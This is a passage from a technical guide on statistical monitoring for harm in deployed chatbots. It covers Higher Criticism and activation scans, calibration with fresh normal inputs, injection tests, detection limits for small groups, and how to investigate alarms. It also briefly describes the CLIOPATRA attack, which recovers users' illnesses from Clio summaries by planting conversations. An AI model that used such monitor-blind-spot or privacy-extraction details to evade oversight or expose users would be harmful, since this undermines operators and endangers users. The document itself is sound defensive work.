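In their simulations with 65,536 values, Higher Criticism had less power when the blocks were larger. It missed the signal in 10% of runs with blocks of about nine values and in 41% of runs with blocks of about 84, even though the runs with larger blocks had five times as many affected values, each shifted slightly less. The false alarm rate was 2% or 3% in both cases because the threshold allowed for the block size.

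The later paper, *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, shows that correlation can make signals easier to detect if the score accounts for it. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.9, and one is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean while the other is exactly at its mean. Neither value is unusual, since a normal input exceeds 1.5 about 7% of the time. But the difference between the two units has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it exceeds 1.5 only about 0.04% of the time.

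Hall and Jin extend this idea to a whole dataset. They use the correlation matrix to transform the values so that the noise is no longer correlated, combine nearby values that may contain parts of the same signal, then calculate Higher Criticism. In a simulation of 1,000 values, each had a correlation of 0.4 with its two neighbours and about 32 contained a signal. At the best threshold, the false alarm and miss rates added up to 14.4% for ordinary Higher Criticism and 0.5% for their version. They conclude that independent noise is the hardest case for a method that uses the correlations properly.

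This method would be difficult to apply to a language model because it requires the correlations between units. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, and the method must invert the matrix of their correlations. The usual estimate of that matrix from 1,500 reference sentences, the number in the study of false statements, cannot be inverted because there are fewer sentences than units. Hall and Jin can simplify the problem when correlation fades with distance along a sequence, but units in a layer have no such order. For most operators, it is more practical to keep the ordinary score and measure how high it gets on normal inputs.

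### Ranking inputs and testing for a fault

Whether an operator needs to correct for correlation depends on how it uses the score. If staff read the 20 highest-scoring conversations each week, the score only has to place harmful conversations near the top more often than chance. The units don't have to be independent for that, although correlation between them may make the ranking worse.

Published results for activation scans mostly measure this kind of performance. Rateike and colleagues' precision and recall figures are valid even if the units were strongly correlated, but they do not give the probability that a scan of only true statements would have produced an equally high score.

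Setting an alarm threshold requires that probability. The formula for Higher Criticism divides by the standard deviation that the count would have if the p-values were independent. In the 100-unit example, a score of 4.6 is therefore only 1.9 true standard deviations, so an operator that set its threshold at 4 would have frequent false alarms.

Even a ranking can be misleading when it compares different sets of units. Fifteen small p-values among 100 strongly correlated units get the same score as 15 among 100 independent units, but are much weaker evidence. A scan that chooses its own units will tend to pick groups that normally respond together.

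### Scoring fresh groups of normal inputs

The practical remedy is to run the scan on normal inputs that are not in the reference sample:

1. Set aside a pool of fresh normal inputs and run them through the same version of the model.
2. Divide them into groups as large as the group under test, keeping each input's row of activations whole.
3. Calculate their p-values using the same reference sample as for the real test.
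4. Run the complete search on each group and record its highest score.
5. Rank the score of the group under test among these scores.

Keeping rows whole preserves the correlation between units, so there is no need to estimate it. The procedure also accounts for a reference sample that is unrepresentative by chance, because such a sample raises the scores of the fresh groups as much as the score of the group under test.

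The inputs must be fresh because the reference inputs have ordinary p-values by construction. In the unlucky-sample example, 9% of new normal conversations rank as high as the top 5% of the reference conversations and so get small p-values, but only 5% of the reference conversations do. A threshold based on the reference conversations would therefore be too low.

Wang and colleagues instead make their copies by redrawing every p-value at random between 0 and 1. They assume that current and past observations are exchangeable when nothing is wrong, which makes each p-value uniform but doesn't make the p-values of different nodes independent. In activation data, redrawing them separately would remove the correlation between units. For the layer of 4,096 units, the copies would average about 205 small p-values per input with a standard deviation of 14, which would put the 5% threshold at about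 228. Roughly a third of real normal inputs would exceed that threshold.

| How the copies are made | Keeps correlation between units | Keeps the effect of an unlucky reference sample |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw each p-value at random | No | No |
| Shuffle each unit's p-values among the inputs | No | Yes |
| Rescore the reference inputs | Yes | No |
| Score fresh normal inputs as whole rows | Yes | Yes |

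For a weekly scan with one false alarm allowed a year, the remedy needs at least 51 fresh groups, or 5,100 inputs if each group has 100. Reusing the same 51 groups every week makes them another shared reference sample. If their highest score happens to be low, the alarm threshold will be too low all year, and there is about a one in eight chance that the true false alarm rate is above 4% a week instead of the intended 1.9%.

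An operator with less data can mix the 100 inputs under test with 900 fresh ones and repeatedly draw 100 whole rows at random from the mixture. If nothing is wrong, the group under test is another random draw, so its rank among the draws gives a valid p-value even though the groups overlap. This test has slightly less power because each draw contains about ten of the inputs under test.

### Linked inputs and changes in use

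The fresh groups are a fair comparison only if they resemble the group under test in every way except the possible fault. Linked users break this condition. Suppose the 100 inputs under test come from ten people who each sent ten nearly identical messages, while the fresh inputs all come from different people. If one message gives a unit a small p-value, the other nine from that person usually do too. About 40% of units will have at least ten small p-values, compared with 3% in the fresh groups, so the scan will raise an alarm about ten ordinary users. To prevent this, the operator must build fresh groups with the same pattern of repeated messages.

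A change in how people use the service has a similar effect. If the fresh inputs date from March and the group under test from September, the scan may detect changes in use caused by the start of the school year. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of conformal p-values for covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. These generally give more weight to the kinds of reference input that have become more common. For a group scan, it may be simpler to draw fresh groups with the same mix of languages and topics as the group under test. Neither approach corrects for a change that the operator hasn't recorded.

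A fault can also be present in both the reference data and the new data. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) points out that if a statistical model is wrong about both in the same way, they remain exchangeable and a conformal test has nothing to detect. A chatbot that has always given bad medical advice in Kannada would likewise pass a comparison with its own earlier conversations.

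Choosing the age of the fresh inputs therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a baseline period. Older inputs are more likely to differ from current use, but recent ones may already contain the harm, which would raise the threshold and could hide the fault.

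## Testing the monitor and investigating an alarm

A monitor can have few false alarms and still miss most real faults. The best check would be to run it on past faults, but few operators have enough well-documented ones. Animal health researchers had the same problem. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* reports finding only a few outbreaks of common horse diseases in the available data, and none of rare ones. The researchers therefore added simulated cases to real records, a method known as an injection test.

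### Injection tests

An AI operator can run the same test on a quiet period, meaning a long stretch of real data with no known fault:

1. Set the alarm threshold using the first part of the quiet period.
2. In the second part, choose a subgroup and a start date, and add extra flags to that subgroup from then on.
3. Run the whole monitor week by week, using only the data it would have had at the time.
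4. Record how long the alarm takes and which subset the scan returns.
5. Repeat with other subgroups, dates and sizes, and run the monitor on the second part with nothing added to count the false alarms.

The two parts have to be separate, because if the operator set the threshold just above the highest score in the untouched weeks, those weeks could never produce a false alarm, whatever the true false-alarm rate.

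A fault's start date matters because faults are harder to see in a busy season. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* describes simulated outbreaks that began on every other day of 2004, which gave 183 datasets for each combination of outbreak and background data.

Precision and recall measure how well the scan locates the fault. Here precision is the share of returned segments that have added flags, and recall is the share of segments with added flags that the scan returns.

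Some alarms would have happened without the added flags. A weekly monitor that averages one false alarm a year has an 18% chance of raising at least one in any ten weeks, so it would seem to detect 18% of ten-week faults even if the faults had no effect on it. The simulations in *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* avoid this error by running the detector on the same data with and without the added cases. They count an alarm as true only if it appears when the cases are added and is absent otherwise.

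*A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, a paper on disease monitoring in England, counts a detection only after alarms on three consecutive days. That rule works less well for a scan with long time windows, because one chance burst can set off all three alarms.

The choice of subgroup can determine the result. *Fast Bayesian scan statistics for multivariate event detection and visualization* (Neill, 2011) compared two scans on simulated outbreaks in the Allegheny County hospital data. One considered only circular regions, and the other considered every subset of places but gave more weight to compact ones. Both calculated the probability that an outbreak had reached each place, instead of returning a single best subset.

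At one false alarm a month, the circular scan took 4.2 days to detect outbreaks in a compact region west of Pittsburgh, and the flexible scan took 4.0. In a long, thin region, the circular scan took 10.4 days and missed almost a third of the outbreaks, while the flexible scan took 8.3 days and missed 5%. An operator that injected faults into only one language at a time could similarly overlook a weakness in detecting faults that affect several languages.

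Halfway through the outbreaks, the circular scan had a precision of 47% and a recall of 86% across all ten regions. The flexible scan had a precision of 65% and a recall of 71%. High recall is more useful for warning everyone who may have been harmed, and high precision for tracing the cause.

### What injected cases leave out

The simulated outbreaks grew by the same amount each day. Neill admits this is unrealistic, but he used it because methods are easy to compare when the outbreak keeps getting worse until each one detects it. Harm from a faulty update would more often start at full strength, or suddenly get worse when somebody changes something else, as happened with Anthropic's routing bug.

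Flags added at random are also spread too evenly among users. The routing bug was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it probably handled the follow-ups too. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of its coding tool's users during that period had at least one message misrouted, but some were affected much more than others. Adding flags in bursts, several to an account, would be more realistic.

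Adding flags to the counts also assumes that the classifier recognises the new harm, or that users report it promptly. The operator can check the first assumption by writing harmful conversations in Kannada and running them through the classifier. If the classifier catches only 40% of them, the operator should add 20 flags, not 50, to simulate a fault that harms 50 people.

Injection tests cover only faults that someone has thought of. Testers also choose subgroups using the attributes in the log, so the scan can always describe the affected subgroup. A real fault might affect a group that the scan cannot describe, such as people who write Kannada in Latin letters but are logged as English speakers. Detection rates from injection tests are therefore probably too high, and an operator should also test the monitor on whatever real faults it has on record. *Epidemic features affecting the performance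 of outbreak detection algorithms* describes a test that used both real health emergencies and simulated outbreaks in the same Chinese surveillance data.

### How large a rise the monitor can detect

An operator can work out part of the result without running a test. The table uses the expectation-based Poisson score with an illustrative threshold of 10.

| Baseline | Smallest count that scores 10 | Rise | Extra cases |
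|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 times | 12 |
| 40 | 72 | 1.8 times | 32 |
| 400 | 493 | 1.23 times | 93 |

Reliable detection requires a larger rise in the underlying rate than this. If a segment's average rises from 4 flags a week to 16, its weekly count reaches 16 only about half the time. For an 80% chance of an alarm in a given week, the averages in the three rows have to rise by factors of almost 5, 2 and 1.28.

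People in small groups therefore get much weaker protection. At the usual flag rate of 0.2%, the first row represents a group with 2,000 conversations a week and the last represents one with 200,000. The risk to the small group can triple without an alarm that week, while a rise of a quarter is enough to trigger one in the large group. A Kannada speaker with three times the usual chance of getting bad medical advice would probably find this unacceptable. An operator that cared only about total harm might still accept it, because the alarm takes 12 extra cases in the small group and 93 in the large one.

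Longer time windows help, but they take time to fill. If the rate doubles in the group with a baseline of four, each week adds about 1.5 to the score, so the score reaches 10 after about seven weeks. With a baseline of 40, it reaches 10 within one week.

The operator could also lower the threshold for small groups, but there are usually so many of them that even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* covers 959 series of disease counts. The series with the smallest baselines had very low false alarm rates, but were so numerous that they produced more false alarms in total than any other baseline category.

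### Describing the flagged group

When the alarm goes off, investigators need to know what the members of the flagged group have in common. *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* (2022) gives a useful list of what to record: the attributes and their values, the group's size, its score, an empirical p-value, and the odds ratio with a 95% confidence interval. The odds ratio compares the odds of the outcome inside the group with the odds outside it. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the search that selected the group, so it will usually make the difference look larger and more certain than it is.

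The description of a flagged group does not show which attributes matter most. Suppose a scan picks out voice conversations in Kannada or Hindi, which have 28 flags against a baseline of 9. Investigators can test this by changing one part of the description at a time and recalculating the score.

| Group | Flags | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada or Hindi, by voice | 28 | 9 | 12.8 |
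| Kannada or Hindi, by text | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Kannada only, by voice | 16 | 4 | 10.2 |
| Hindi only, by voice | 12 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Kannada or English, by voice | 35 | 24 | 2.2 |

The excess disappears completely in text, while each of the two languages shows an excess in voice. Speech recognition for these languages is therefore a better place to start investigating than the model that writes the answers. The last row is harder to interpret because English adds a baseline of 20 with nothing unusual in it, which would dilute any pattern.

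*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues, 2021) automates this kind of substitution. The study used US insurance records for 337,078 patients with knee arthritis, about 4% of whom had joint replacement surgery. A subset scan picked out 135,115 patients aged 55 to 64, in three regions and five employment categories. Their surgery rate was 6%, compared with 3% for the other patients.

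The method ranks each value in the description by how far the average outcome for everyone with that value differs from the overall average. It then replaces values with others from outside the group, starting with the highest-ranked. Replacing "Medicare retiree", which ranked first, with "other or unknown" lowered the score only from 500 to 466. The same replacement for "early retiree" lowered it to 353. Age ranked sixth, but changing the age band was the only replacement that left the result no longer statistically significant.

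The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which values drove the score. Testing every substitution is safer when there are only a few. The p-value did not help much either, because it stayed at 0.0196 for most of the changes. That is 1/51, the lowest value possible with 50 simulated copies, so a large fall in the score could leave the p-value unchanged.

Mulang' and colleagues conclude that patients in the group would not have had surgery if they had been a different age. Their data cannot support this, because the substitution compares different people, who may differ in more than age. Similarly, the table in the chatbot example suggests where to look for the cause but does not prove that speech recognition is at fault. The method also changes only one value at a time, so it can miss a pattern that depends on two.

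### Investigating the alarm

Most alarms in comparable systems are false. The Vaccine Safety Datalink checks the medical records of about nine million Americans every week for a short list of possible side effects. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that it raised ten alarms in three years, nine of them spurious. Causes of the false alarms included inaccurate baselines, changes in how doctors recorded illnesses, unsuitable comparison groups and chance. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* mentions a pilot study that reviewed about 500 statistical signals in British medical records and closed more than 400 at the first stage of checking.

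The remaining alarm in the Datalink led to a change in national vaccination policy. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) apparently describes the same case, in which a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. An investigation has to rule out the nine false alarms without dismissing the real one.

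It helps to decide beforehand what would count as a reason to dismiss an alarm. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes a procedure from Mini-Sentinel, a US drug-safety programme, that starts with a written assessment plan for the product. Staff then check the data and the program code, and repeat the analysis with different designs. For an AI system, a sensible order is:

| Step | Observation that would dismiss the alarm |
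|---|---|
| 1. Read the flagged records | No more of them are really harmful than in a normal week |
| 2. Count distinct people and events | One copied prompt or a few heavy users produced the excess, and this often happens |
| 3. Check for changes in the classifier, product or user mix | The excess disappears with the old classifier, or with a baseline corrected for the new use |
| 4. Look for press coverage | Reports rose after an article, but the harms they describe happened at the usual rate |
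| 5. Test the same subset on later data | The count returns to its baseline, although nobody has fixed anything |
| 6. Estimate the harm | A random sample shows no more harm in this group than in similar ones |

Reading 28 conversations takes only a few hours if somebody on the team speaks Kannada and Hindi. Readers who expect to find a fault may see one where there is none, so they should also get some flagged conversations from earlier weeks without knowing which are which. Suppose they judge eight of the 28 to be harmful. About half of the usual nine flags are harmful, so the expected number is 4.5. Eight is not far above that (p = 0.09), so classifier errors account for most of the excess flags.

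Failure to reproduce a fault is not a good reason to dismiss it. When Anthropic investigated complaints about its coding tool in 2026, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments had made one of the bugs harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

The second step can show that an alarm belongs in a different category. Tamkin and colleagues describe heavy traffic from several accounts that proved to be reselling access to Claude without permission. If an alarm about harm to a language group has this cause, the operator should close it and reopen it as misuse. The operator should also read the records before counting people, because a single user may have been badly hurt.

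For the third step, the operator needs a list of everything that has changed, including routine changes. Complaints to Anthropic jumped on 29 August 2025, but the company did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change because it was routine. If voice use in Kannada and Hindi has tripled since the baseline period, the correct baseline is 27 and the 28 flags are normal. But an update that changed the chatbot's answers is a possible cause of the harm, so finding one is not a reason to dismiss the alarm.

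A change in how events are recorded can reverse a comparison. When Davis and other researchers first tried the Datalink's method on old data, the new whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, contrary to earlier trials. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the new vaccine had the lower risk.

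Press coverage affects complaints more than it affects automatic flags. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* warns that public attention stimulates voluntary reports to VAERS, particularly during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. If complaints about a chatbot double after an article while classifier flags and random audits stay the same, the harm has probably not become more common. The complaints may still describe a real fault that existed before the article.

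In the fifth step, the threshold no longer has to account for searching across subsets, because the subset is now fixed. If the rate is still at its baseline of nine flags a week, the chance of 15 or more in the following week is about 4%. If the rate has doubled, that chance is 79%, so testing after one week would miss about a fifth of such faults. With two weeks of data and a threshold of 26 flags, the chance of confirming the fault is over 95%.

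Two weeks is too long to wait if the flags concern drug overdoses, so the operator should withdraw the update first, although a fall in flags afterwards will no longer show that the alarm was false. For less serious faults, the operator can return a random half of users to the earlier version and compare the two halves.

Estimating the harm comes last because it needs counts from later weeks. The count that raised the alarm is likely to be too high, since the scan selected it for being extreme. Suppose later weeks average 20 flags, 15 of them confirmed harmful by readers. Suppose also that the group has about 4,500 conversations a week, and that a random sample of 300 unflagged conversations contains three harmful ones. That suggests about 45 unflagged harmful conversations a week, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 to 130. The flags could easily account for less than half of the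 harm.

### Groups that seldom report

Groups that rarely complain are harder to protect, even if they report at a steady rate. Suppose two groups of equal size suffer the same amount of harm, but one normally sends 20 complaints a week and the other sends four. At a threshold of 10, the first group needs 44 complaints to raise an alarm, which is 2.2 times its baseline, while the second needs 16, which is four times its baseline. If members of the second group stop complaining because nothing happens when they do, even a fourfold rise in harm might not raise an alarm.

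Complaints alone do not show how readily each group reports harm. The Datalink avoids this problem by searching medical records for illnesses, whether or not anyone blames a vaccine. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to audit a random sample of conversations from every group, including groups with no complaints. Rare harms require auditing many conversations, since a sample of 300 will usually contain no cases if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

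An independent source can also help dismiss false alarms. After a meningitis vaccine went on sale in 2005, VAERS received a worrying cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The Datalink showed no increase. Davis notes that its records still included fairly few vaccinated people, but the result was reassuring enough for vaccination to continue.

### Whether to record sensitive attributes

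A scan can find harm to a group only if the data identify that group. The excess of myocarditis in young men was visible because the reports included age and sex. An operator that doesn't record ethnicity, disability or religion can't scan for harm to groups defined by them, and language or country is often a poor substitute. Leaving out such attributes mainly hides unequal treatment from the operator and anyone who might hold it to account, without preventing it.

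The case against collecting these attributes is also strong. A log that links people's religion or health to their private conversations would be valuable to thieves, hostile governments and the company's own marketing department. Many users would refuse to answer, perhaps especially those with most reason to be afraid, so the data would be incomplete where it mattered most. The operator could instead guess the attributes from what people write, but would often be wrong, and many people would find the guessing intrusive. Adding attributes also raises the alarm threshold.

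Findings about a group can harm its members even without identifying anyone, which Tamkin and colleagues call a risk to group privacy. For example, a headline about self-harm among speakers of one language could lead to prejudice against all of them. Partly to prevent misuse, the version of Clio they describe does not support analysis by geography, so it would be poorly suited to finding a fault confined to one country.

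An operator could ask volunteers for sensitive details and keep the answers outside the main log. But if 1% of users took part, a group's baseline of 400 flags would fall to four among the volunteers, and the smallest detectable rise would go from 1.23 times the baseline to 4 times. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

The Datalink uses another arrangement, in which each health organisation keeps its patients' records behind its own firewall. A coordinating centre sends out the program, and the organisations return only the minimum data needed. The weekly files contain five to ten variables, with counts divided by age and sex. Davis advises resisting requests to add more, such as ethnicity or other illnesses, because extra variables slow the routine work. An independent body could similarly hold sensitive attributes for an AI company's users and return only counts.

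On balance, collecting such attributes is most justified for systems that can do serious harm, such as those that give medical advice or decide on loans, if a separate body holds the data and cannot use them for anything else. For a general chatbot, it seems better to start with language, product and age band, and ask for more only when an investigation requires it.

### Small cells and privacy

Even ordinary attributes can identify someone when a table cell covers few people. If a public table shows one self-harm flag for Kannada voice users over 65 in a particular town, neighbours may guess who it was. Hiding cells with fewer than ten people does not always prevent this. If one table gives 12 flags for a whole district and another gives 11 for the district without that town, a reader can subtract to find the town's hidden count.

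Summaries written by language models have similar weaknesses. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data recovered that person's illness in up to 65% of cases, despite the minimum cluster size and the filters. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks from such summaries.

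Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. Anthropic staff read every cluster before sharing it, and the company reported that a privacy audit had not identified any users. CLIOPATRA counters that the audit did not consider outsiders who could both add conversations and see the summaries.

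Each institution received results from about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic. In a sample of that size, a group with 0.2% of the traffic has about 500 conversations. At a flag rate of 0.2%, its baseline is one flag, and it would need nine flags to score 10. Such samples are well suited to studying how people use Claude, which was the pilot's purpose. But outsiders who wanted to find harm in groups this small would need far more conversations, and access to clusters that privacy rules normally remove.
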